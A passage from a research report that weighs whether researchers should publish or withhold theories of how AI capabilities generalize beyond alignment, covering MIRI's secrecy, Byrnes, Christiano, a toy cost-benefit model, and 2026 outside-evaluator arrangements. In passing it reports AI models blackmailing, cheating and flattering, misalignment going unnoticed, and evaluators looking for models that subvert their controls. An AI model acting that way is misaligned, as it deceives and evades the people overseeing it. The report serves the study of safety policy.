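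Another suggestion is that donors could pay a researcher to work on secret ideas because her published work is good, without taking advice from her that rests on the secret part. In the example, a 17 per cent chance that the theory is correct could easily justify a salary, but it is a poor basis for telling other researchers what to work on.

People can also lose a lot by assuming that a good secret reason must exist. One LessWrong commenter gives the example of the American Space Shuttle. Its public justification was that it would save money, but the figures didn't support this. In his telling, Soviet planners wrongly concluded that the Americans must have a hidden use for it, and built their own shuttle to be ready.

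Keeping a wrong idea secret may do little harm. Byrnes suggested that a researcher who expects developers to find and publish an idea anyway might keep it to herself and work on something else, which he called a great strategy if the idea turns out to be mistaken. Publishing a wrong idea would also do little harm. Secrecy does more harm if the researcher keeps relying on the theory, because it then shapes her predictions and her advice to governments while nobody else can point out the error.

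### The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable

Critics also say that the published part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument can't be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They say the theory makes no clear predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They don't demand evidence from a superintelligence itself, since none exists yet.

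Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect AI with today's command of language to be so easy to make friendly, but when it arrived, said their theory had always allowed for it. Yudkowsky and Soares's book warns that a friendly chatbot might have many possible goals, most of them dangerous. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also have many possible goals, including poisoning everyone, and that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

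They don't mention withheld reasons, but secrecy makes the charge harder to answer. A reader who finds the public theory vague can't tell whether it is vague or Yudkowsky has a precise version that he won't publish. A precise version should yield predictions, and he could publish some of those without the explanation. Readers could then check the predictions against what happens and judge how much to trust the reasoning he withholds. Predictions about how a system's goals will change would probably be the safest to publish.

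Yudkowsky usually answers that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as when they know that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human but not which moves it will make. Barnett has called this a cop-out. He accepts that chemists can predict how a reaction will end better than they can predict its intermediate stages, but says they have strong theory and evidence about the end state, which nobody has for AI. Another commenter added that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. Even if the chess analogy supports the general warning, it doesn't support the mechanism, which is about the steps.

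Defenders of the book have replied without appealing to anything secret. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., answers that essay point by point and restates the book's argument. The book argues that training gives an AI goals that match, at best, what the training happened to reward. Those goals are hard to predict and unlikely to include human flourishing, and a sufficiently capable AI would win a conflict over them. Anyone can check each step, and S.K. disagrees with the essay's writers, Barnett and colleagues, about real evidence. They say that the bad behaviour the book cites, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, is human and not alien. S.K. answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals, which is not a common human failing.

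One commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic. A weak system may never show the behaviour that would make a stronger one dangerous, so the lack of examples proves little. Another commenter pointed out that the general case for risk doesn't depend on the book's claim that AI will have alien preferences, since an extremely powerful AI could be disastrous if its aims merely left out some of what people care about. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post whose author expects developers to solve alignment step by step, still says that arguments can be unfalsifiable and have little evidence without being wrong.

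These replies show that a reader can take the danger seriously without believing in anyone's secret. They give less support to the claim that capabilities will generalize suddenly. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist control and AI that could kill everyone. They say Microsoft is already somewhere in between, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which developers can notice problems and fix them.

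The book argues that the speed may not matter. In its analogy, if people tried to enslave dragons, the dragons would turn on them once fully grown, however long that took. S.K. makes a similar point with the forecast *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI one version at a time and still fails to notice that it has become misaligned. Both answers make the warning depend less on a sudden change. A sceptic who wants to know why the change should be sudden still needs the mechanism, which Soares's outline doesn't supply.

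## What secrecy costs in alignment research

Like sceptics, researchers who already fear the sharp left turn and want to prevent it lack an explanation of the mechanism. They have little more than Soares's outline to work from.

Soares has complained that hardly any alignment researchers try to solve the problem of keeping an AI aligned once its capabilities generalize. In a follow-up to his June 2022 post, he considered whether each of about a dozen research plans would solve it. One plan was to train a second AI to report what the first one knows, so that developers could catch the first one contemplating deception and train it not to. Soares objected that an AI might gain many of its new abilities outside training, as humans gained theirs from culture, in which case more training might not fix the problem. The second AI might also stop understanding the first one's concepts. He imagined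 someone who scans animals' brains throughout evolution and learns to read the visual cortex, only for one species to invent a language and start thinking about topology.

Soares considered alignment no harder than other hard scientific problems, but he worried that so few people were working on it. He would start to think the odds of solving it were good if 200 people were pursuing 100 largely unrelated approaches, even if he doubted each one. He counted three to six people doing one promising kind of work and predicted "death by problem not assailed".

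Soares's objections depend on his view of where capabilities come from. Vivek Hebbar, a younger researcher, had suggested to him that each step of training might teach an AI a little skill and a little of what its developers value. Soares answered that much of the skill would come from elsewhere. Hebbar would need to know Soares's reasons to check this claim or design a plan that allows for it. Soares wants more people to work on the problem, but he hasn't given them an explanation they may need.

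The outline is enough for some alignment researchers. Soares thought John Wentworth, who studies whether all minds organize their concepts in a common format, was working on the real problem, though he doubted Wentworth would succeed. He thought most of the field was working on something else. If he is right, an explanation that changed those researchers' minds could do more for alignment than any single project.

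### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

Hebbar, Thomas Kwa and Peter Barnett began work at MIRI in September 2022 to characterize the sharp left turn, and three others joined later. Soares mentored them loosely, talking to them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discuss how the work went, and other team members add their own views.

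According to Kwa, Soares wouldn't tell the team about most of his models because they were too close to capability insights. Soares thought good researchers could manage without them, and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa says secrecy kept him from hearing some of Soares's models of why capabilities can generalize further than alignment. Kwa worked with Soares, while the reviewer of Soares's post could only guess that he was holding something back. Soares has said that some of his ideas might speed up capabilities if he tried, but he hasn't claimed to be sure that they work.

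The rules also cut the team off from criticism. Members could share their own ideas but needed permission to share Soares's. Since they were there to learn to think like Soares, they couldn't easily tell which ideas were their own, and they would have needed a long conversation about where an idea came from before sharing it. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares has since explained that the agreement left such decisions to Hebbar's judgement, though the rest of the team may not have realized this. When the team finally talked to an alignment researcher outside the project, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had known about them.

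Kwa was disappointed with the project's results. He thinks the project would have been more likely to succeed if the team had known all of Soares's models, but he isn't sure. He also blames the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Barnett says the team often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, agrees that the project solved no part of alignment, but he found the secrecy basically reasonable and learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. Soares replied that he had agreed only reluctantly to give the team some of his time. There was only one team and nothing to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of the failure came from secrecy.

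Kwa had joined partly because he thought Soares might understand dangers that everyone else in alignment neglected. He found that researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, were already thinking about them. Some of what Soares withheld may therefore have been less new than the team hoped. If so, withholding it did less harm to alignment research, and publishing it would also have helped developers less.

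### Byrnes on knowledge X and idea Y

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes also describes telling other alignment researchers that he won't answer questions about parts of how he expects people to build AGI, because all his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards". They protest that his answers would help them do good safety research. He thinks that research belongs in the endgame, his name for the period when developers have, or are about to have, AI that could escape control and cause a catastrophe.

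A reader objected that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it. The reader argued that the important secrets will be out by the endgame anyway, so researchers might make more progress if they worked as though the endgame had already begun.

Byrnes restated the disagreement in terms of X, a correct piece of secret knowledge that is a key ingredient for building AGI, and Y, an alignment idea that the reader could work out after hearing X. He took the reader to be asking for X so that work on Y could begin. He answered that somebody will publish X sooner or later, the reader can work on Y then, and there is plenty of other useful alignment research to do in the meantime. If Google DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work on Y. The company could also go more slowly, because its competitors wouldn't have X.

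He could share X privately, but in a footnote he gives reasons he might not want to. He may not know the other researcher well, or the researcher may reasonably want to publish. He also suggests that secrets may be a "giant awful mess" that he doesn't want to inflict on anyone. That description fits what happened to Kwa's team.

Whether Y can wait depends on how long Y takes and how soon dangerous AI follows the discovery of X. The leading developer in the earlier example would discover X by itself in 6 months and need another 4 months to build something with it. Suppose that what it builds is dangerous, and that alignment researchers learn X as soon as the developer does.

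| | Secret, computers ready in month 8 | Published, computers ready in month 8 | Secret, computers ready now | Published, computers ready now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn X | Month 6 | Today | Month 6 | Today |
| Dangerous system is ready | Month 10 | Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 4 |
| Time for Y | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Time for other alignment research | 10 months | 8 months | 10 months | 4 months |

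Byrnes is right if the computers are ready now. In that case, publication brings the dangerous system forward by as much as it brings Y forward, so researchers get no extra time for Y, and all other alignment research loses six months. He compares hurrying towards the endgame to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years.

If the developer has to wait for computers, publication doubles the time for Y but leaves two months less for other work. If Y takes six months, the extra time could allow researchers to finish it. If Y takes three months, they can finish it either way, and if it takes a year, they can't finish it at all, so secrecy is better in both cases. In general, publication gives Y an extra *d* − *a* months, where *d* is how long the developer would have taken to find X and *a* is how much sooner the system is ready. This is the time that publication saves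 the developer but that the developer can't use.

Byrnes's own post gives reasons to doubt that Y can wait. He expects researchers in the endgame to be very short of time, because if they don't deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. He thinks conceptual research probably needs years, and persuading others of the results may take years more. Researchers might also discover that their approach to AGI is wrong, with no time left to start again. If Y is work of this kind, anyone who waits for a developer to discover X will have to do Y when there is least time. Publishing X today would help only to the extent that it doesn't also bring the endgame forward.

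Byrnes's advice to do something else meanwhile is also harder to accept for anyone who shares Soares's view of the field. Byrnes can point to long lists of open problems, including 200 projects in interpretability. Soares supports interpretability research, but if he is right about the rest of the field, researchers who wait for X will spend much of that time on work that won't help.

Byrnes also assumes that someone will discover X. Developers used scaling laws for years before anyone could derive the exponents, so they might make capabilities generalize by trial and error without ever working out why. In that case nobody would publish X, and researchers waiting for it would never start on Y. But then, contrary to what Byrnes stipulated, X wouldn't be a key ingredient for building AGI, and publishing it would probably be less dangerous than he supposes.

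### Research that more people can't speed up

More people can finish some research sooner, but other research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on understanding the one before. Similarly, ten painters can paint ten rooms in the time one painter takes to paint one, but they still have to let the first coat dry before starting the second.

The distinction matters for a common defence of work that advances both alignment and capabilities. Differential technological development is the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that make us safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Some researchers conclude from this idea that their work does good overall if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares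 doesn't accept this argument and says that in most such cases the research does more harm than good.

Soares gives a deliberately simplified example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and someone's research brings it two years closer. Even if that research also completes all 900 separable person-years, the four long pieces would still need another year when AGI arrives, which Soares calls "a death sentence".

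The numbers are invented, and one commenter found them confusing. Another pointed out that all of Soares's real examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually sequential. The commenter argued that engineers can divide up their work much more, as they did when technology advanced quickly in wartime. A defender of the note replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody has worked out how to align an AI even in principle. Once someone does, the defender said, many engineers could help.

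Soares thinks that learning to aim an AI at a chosen goal probably requires a lot of sequential theory, so he would presumably say the same of much of Y. Byrnes makes a similar claim about conceptual research. The reader who wanted to hear X described alignment as an engineering problem, which many people could work on at once. Each view of Y fits the other side's conclusion better. If Y is engineering, developers could assign hundreds of people to it after discovering X, and waiting would do relatively little harm. If Y is theory that takes 25 years and can't begin without X, and AGI is 26 years away, then waiting two years for X would leave too little time to finish Y, as would bringing AGI two years closer. Publishing X today would leave enough time as long as it brought AGI forward by no more than a year.

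Soares is more favourable to theoretical work on how minds pursue goals, even though it might also advance capabilities. He wants more people to do it, provided they don't publish advances that would bring AGI much closer. He expects it would help considerably with the problem of capabilities generalizing further than alignment if it went far better than he thinks likely. So he seems to accept that explaining the mechanism would help alignment, and to object mainly to developers reading the explanation.

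AI may be making research less sequential. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide work and combine the results as a technology, and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days, so 25 years now looks very long for a piece of pure mathematics. In alignment, though, the slow part may be finding the right question, and 10,000 agents won't necessarily find it sooner.

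### Two arguments for sharing more

The 2023 essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* criticizes what it calls individual withdrawal, in which people worried about AI decline to do useful work in case it speeds AI up. Its examples include MIRI's secrecy policy and Kwa's remarks about his team, so it isn't independent evidence about either. The essay argues that researchers who keep quiet do worse work, because they avoid promising topics and can't talk freely even to one another, and that the people building the most powerful systems then don't see the alignment research they need. It also argues that working out how to build an aligned general intelligence requires knowing how to build a general intelligence, so avoiding research that might help capabilities means avoiding the alignment research most likely to succeed.

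The last argument supports the idea that Y depends on X. It doesn't show that publishing X is safe, since by the same reasoning the most useful alignment research would also be the most useful to developers. The essay describes the benefit of withdrawal as a minor slowdown but doesn't estimate its size.

Byrnes disliked the essay's tone but restated its points as real costs that other considerations might outweigh. He agreed that alignment researchers work better and faster when they share freely, and that the part they withhold may be essential. He added that MIRI's secrets may not be alignment research, even if they bear on it, and that he couldn't judge the policy without knowing them. He thought the essay overlooked ideas like X, which he believes are clearly better kept secret. He decides about everything else case by case, which he finds stressful, and says he will never know whether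 he decided correctly.

The essay's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about speeding AI up and thought only about making it safer. Byrnes replied that some actions speed AI up a great deal and do almost nothing for safety, and that people who have decided in advance not to look for such actions won't notice them. His approach to deciding is convincing, but someone has to estimate the harms and benefits, and the researchers who would benefit from hearing X can't contribute to the estimate.

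Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, estimated the benefits of sharing a different kind of information, about what language models can do. A team at ARC was testing language models as agents that carried out tasks in several steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that the team should publish more of its tests and results, along with details of how the agents worked where these were hard to separate from the results. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding AI up.

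One reason is that he thought speeding up AI would do less harm than people feared. He guessed that if better agents bring AI progress forward by a day now, they will slow it by half a day later, because developers will already have made the easiest improvements. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, since researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the ones they worry about. The half day gained later would then make up for the day lost now. But he was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days instead of half a day. At 0 the whole day is lost, and at 0.9 the world gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a present day.

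This is a weaker argument for publishing the mechanism. Developers can only make up the half day if they would have found the improvement later anyway. If the mechanism is an idea they would otherwise miss for years, publishing it might put them permanently ahead. Christiano also expected test results to help governments and companies take precautions in time, because the results would inform outsiders more than developers, who already know their own models well. But developers could learn something new from an explanation of how to make capabilities generalize. His argument applies better to evidence that a sudden jump is coming, which would help outsiders prepare even if it didn't show how to cause one.

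### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

Nobody has measured how much secrecy has held back alignment research, but an economist has measured how it affected later invention in another field. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, or about one patent application in 25, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders together in November 1945.

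Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date as a natural experiment. Secrecy orders delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but didn't significantly affect the timing of patents filed in 1945. If secrecy held back later inventors, they should have built less on the secret patents from 1940 than on those from 1945. Gross compared each group with non-secret patents of the same class and year, and checked whether later patents cited them.

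He found the difference he was looking for among patents from firms and inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940, relative to the comparison patents. He found no effect in the full sample or among the government's research contractors. The contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which might explain why secrecy did less harm to work that built on theirs.

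The loss was mostly temporary. Longer secrecy made a patent less likely to be cited by inventions three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. Patenting in the most affected fields was growing quickly before and after the war, so the effect on invention overall may have been small, though he couldn't measure it reliably.

Secrecy also seems to have kept these inventions from spreading, though part of the burden fell on other inventors. Gross found that technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and books in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

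Citations don't show whether a later invention made a technology safer or more powerful. If secrecy about the mechanism had a similar effect, it would delay both alignment and capabilities research, although its supporters intend to delay only capabilities research. Losing three or four years of alignment research might be bearable if dangerous AI is decades away, but it could be disastrous if dangerous AI arrives within those years.

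Firms that had received many secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the affected fields until at least 1960, and the effect was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. Alignment researchers have less reason to leave their field, because these firms had lost the chance to profit from their inventions as well as the freedom to discuss them. But a researcher who follows Byrnes's advice and works on other problems for five years will have new skills, colleagues and funding by the time X appears, and may not want to start again on Y.

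## Weighing publication, secrecy and limited disclosure

Secrecy slows developers down, but it also slows alignment researchers and stops critics from finding mistakes. Someone who has an explanation of how AI capabilities generalize can compare these effects by putting a rough number on each. The model below, made for this report, uses invented numbers to illustrate how the considerations fit together, not how large they are.

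### A simple model

The model needs seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the mechanism is right.
- *u* is the chance, if it is right, that a developer acts on it who otherwise would not have had it.
- *s* is the number of months by which that developer then speeds up capable AI.
- *a* is the chance, if it is right, that alignment researchers use it.
- *g* is the number of months of alignment progress they gain by using it.
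- *e* is the value of exposing the error if the mechanism is wrong, also in months of alignment progress.
- *k* is the number of months of alignment progress needed to offset one month of lost time.

(The earlier formula for acceleration used *a* and *k* for other things. Its result is *s* here, which can't exceed the time developers would have taken to find the mechanism themselves.)

The expected harm of publishing is *p* × *u* × *s* months of lost time. Alignment research gains *p* × *a* × *g*, and scrutiny adds (1 − *p*) × *e*. Publication beats secrecy if

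*pag* + (1 − *p*)*e* > *kpus*

If losing a month meant losing only a month of alignment research, *k* would be 1. Governments also lose a month to prepare, so *k* is 2 in the three cases below. Each case also assumes that the mechanism has an even chance of being right.

| | Vague account | Usable mechanism, nobody else near | Usable mechanism, rival four months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 5% | 50% | 50% |
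| *s* | 1 month | 24 months | 4 months |
| *a* | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| *g* | 1 month | 8 months | 8 months |
| *e* | 0.2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Harm, multiplied by *k* | 0.05 | 12 | 2 |
| Alignment gain | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gain from scrutiny | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net effect of publishing | +0.15 | −8.6 | +1.4 |
| Publication wins if *k* is below | 8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |

Publishing the vague account gains the equivalent of four or five days. Developers can do little with it, alignment researchers can do only slightly more, and critics have trouble refuting it because it is so imprecise.

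The other two cases differ only in *s*, but they lead to opposite answers. If nobody else is close to finding the mechanism, publication does harm equivalent to losing more than eight months of alignment progress. Publication does more good than harm when a rival will have the mechanism in four months, though not if *k* is set at 4.

Christiano guesses that time gained later makes up for time lost now. If so, *k* would be close to zero, and publication would be the best choice in every case. But his guess fits the case with a nearby rival much better than the case without one.

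The chance that the mechanism is right, *p*, multiplies both the harm and the alignment gain. In the case with the nearby rival, raising *p* from 10 to 90 per cent raises the weighted harm from 0.4 to 3.6 months and the alignment gain from 0.48 to 4.32. The gain stays 1.2 times the harm, so becoming surer of her theory tells a researcher that more is at stake but doesn't help her decide whether to publish. Two people who agree that a theory is almost certainly right can still disagree about publishing it because they disagree about *s* or *k*.

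Confidence in the theory affects the decision only by changing the value of scrutiny, which is highest when the theory is probably wrong. If nobody else is near the mechanism, secrecy is better once *p* exceeds about 9 per cent. A listener who gives a sincere claimant a 17 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier example, should favour secrecy by 1.6 months. If false claims are so common that the chance is only 6.6 per cent, the listener should favour publication by 0.6 months.

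### Where the model misleads

The model lets a month gained offset a month lost, but nobody can take back a published idea or make up for extinction with later research. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to protect the long-term future, summarized writings on infohazards for the EA Forum, including one that proposes a similar formula with a different unit. That formula takes the increase in humanity's chance of survival from being better prepared and subtracts the increase in risk from informing dangerous people. These probabilities account for extinction better than months do, though most people would find them even harder to estimate.

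The inputs also depend on one another. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered whether to publish work that reverse-engineers neural networks. They thought that the more such work helps alignment, the more it would probably help capabilities. One commenter on their post called it "all one tech tree" and compared it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. Another commenter replied that getting more performance out of training is hard even for the many people who try, so other researchers will seldom do it by accident.

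If the first commenter is right, *u* and *a* rise and fall together, so adding detail to an explanation multiplies the harm and the alignment gain by the same factor. The level of detail, like confidence, then doesn't affect which is larger. That depends on how many months capabilities and alignment each gain, and on how much harm a lost month does. A writer can improve the balance only by finding a detail that helps one more than the other.

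The result in the third case also depends on whether the rival would publish its discovery. If it would, alignment researchers would have the mechanism in four months anyway, so they gain less from learning it now. If *g* falls from 8 months to 3, the net gain of 1.4 months becomes a net loss of 0.1 months.

Short timelines also reduce *g*. Researchers might need two years of work with the mechanism to gain eight months of progress, and most of that gain would come too late if dangerous AI arrives in one year. But *s* shrinks too, because publication can't bring dangerous AI forward by 24 months if it is only 12 months away. Suppose that in the second case *s* falls to 6 and *g* to 3. The net loss from publishing is then 1.1 months instead of 8.6. Secrecy is still better, but by much less unless the last months before dangerous AI are so valuable that *k* should be far above 2.

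### The unilateralist's curse

The model has one person deciding, but several people may hold the same idea, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the result in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose publication would do harm, and each of *N* people has a chance *q* of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently and act on their own judgement, the chance that somebody publishes is

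1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If ten people each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 65 per cent. With twenty people it is 88 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, just as the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win the auction and overpay.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg give a closely related example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked and all of them kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that this was worse than helping more countries build the bomb.

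One remedy is for the people who hold an idea to discuss it, but this works badly when they don't know who the others are or when telling one another is the act in dispute. Each of them can instead assume that she is the most optimistic of the group and require a larger expected benefit before acting. In the paper's example with four people, each should publish only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. They can also vote. If ten people each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about one in 7,000. Someone who can't contact the others can try to imagine how they would vote.

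The curse works in the other direction when any one member can block publication. At MIRI's closed retreats, for example, nobody could share an idea outside without everyone's support. If each of ten people has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful idea dangerous, the group has a 65 per cent chance of suppressing it.

The figure of 65 per cent also depends on the errors being independent. Ten researchers who read the same forum and learned from the same mentor may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the chance that somebody publishes is 10 per cent, however many researchers there are, and a vote does not lower it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, makes a different objection, that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse.

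A less technical objection is that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede this, and also that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the Vietnam War, if he had imagined everyone with access voting on it. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars used to be so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession.

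Their answer implies that the right amount of caution depends on how cautious a group already is. People worried about AI may already be too cautious. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought LessWrong rewarded caution about capabilities too much, and Kwa's team at MIRI was reluctant to share even its own ideas. Among researchers like these, a rule against acting alone could keep harmless explanations secret. Such a rule makes more sense where publishing earns people prizes and jobs.

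### Delay and closed networks

Someone who can't decide whether to publish can wait, which helps most when she expects to learn something. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is four months from the mechanism and a 20 per cent chance that nobody else is near. Publishing at once would lose 0.6 months on average. If she could find out within a few weeks which is true, and published only if a rival was close, she would gain about 1.1 months, minus whatever she lost by waiting. Asking an AI model to look for the mechanism would quickly test how hard it is to find, but she might be sending her question to the developer she is worried about.

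Delaying publication keeps the choice open, but it gives alignment researchers and critics nothing in the meantime and can become permanent by default. If the delay lasts until there is a fix, as when computer security researchers wait to publicize a flaw, everyone at least knows what they are waiting for. But the wait will never end if nobody can make alignment generalize without knowing the mechanism, so whoever delays also needs to set a date to reconsider.

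A closed network lets some researchers use the mechanism while keeping it secret from others. Soares proposed one for interpretability, and Hobbhahn and Chan recommend a more flexible version. Hobbhahn and Chan found no general answer to whether interpretability researchers should publish, so they suggest weighing how easily each finding would advance alignment against how much it would advance capabilities. Under their proposal, researchers would first show the riskiest work to a few trusted people and organizations. They could post other work on a specialist forum, where a large share of readers care about alignment, or submit it to a conference, where most don't.

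They advise caution with foundational insights, which can change how developers design and train models, and much less caution with new evidence for a known result. A causal account of how capabilities generalize would be among the most foundational insights. They also warn that a few findings account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether a major one would be safe to publish.

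The formula for the curse also applies to leaks. If each of 20 members has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the idea in a year, the chance that it gets out within two years is 55 per cent. With five members the chance is 18 per cent, but five people will make less progress and catch fewer mistakes. A late leak does less harm than an early one, because by then developers are closer to finding the idea themselves. The network still has to exclude someone. Researchers who are new or live far from the others are the most likely to be left out, and also the most likely to see what the members have all missed.

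### Confidential outside review

In the earlier example, passing review raised a theory's chance of being right from 17 per cent to 77 per cent. That calculation doesn't require the review to be public, so a few outsiders could examine the mechanism, keep its content secret and announce only their conclusions. Leading developers began using such arrangements in 2026, though to assess risk and not to test a theory of generalization.

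On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Outside evaluators will see much of that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted information.

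Two reports that METR published on 5 November show how such a review can let outsiders correct a developer's account of itself without publishing its secrets. They came from a separate project that began earlier, in which METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. It also compared the company's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic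 risk but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't check the redacted evidence, and another reviewer might have read it differently, since much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

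That is very close to Yudkowsky's reason for silence, and it gives the second premise some support because it comes from someone who knows what developers can use. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and a company preparing to sell shares would want to hide it from rivals even if the danger were small.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what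 employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Critics noticed that Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees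 they may interview.

A person with a secret mechanism could copy the better terms. She could let outsiders choose some of the reviewers, and agree beforehand that the reviewers will publish their verdict even if it is embarrassing. They could report whether the idea is new, whether it survives their objections, whether a developer could use it, and how much of their evidence they had to leave out. Reviewers who had worked at a leading developer could judge *u* much better than most alignment researchers can.

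They would still face two difficulties that METR's staff know well. Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits even to METR, and The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what reviewers need to judge risk. For a theory of generalization the overlap might be almost complete, since reviewers would most need to test the part that a developer could use. The second difficulty is that every additional reviewer might leak the idea or have it stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case.

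A review also does little for alignment research unless the reviewers do that research themselves. In the model, it provides most of the scrutiny but almost none of the alignment gain, so it is better suited to theories that are probably wrong.

### Toy models and sealed predictions

A toy model could provide some of that alignment gain. If someone built a small system whose capabilities suddenly generalized while its alignment did not, researchers could try to prevent the failure there, even without knowing what would cause it in a large model. The builder would have to choose the example carefully, because a toy model that isolates a missing ability may help developers more than one that isolates a failure of alignment. Fu and his colleagues, for example, needed only two miniature tests to design a better layer. A method that works on the toy model may also fail on a large model for reasons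 that only the full mechanism would explain.

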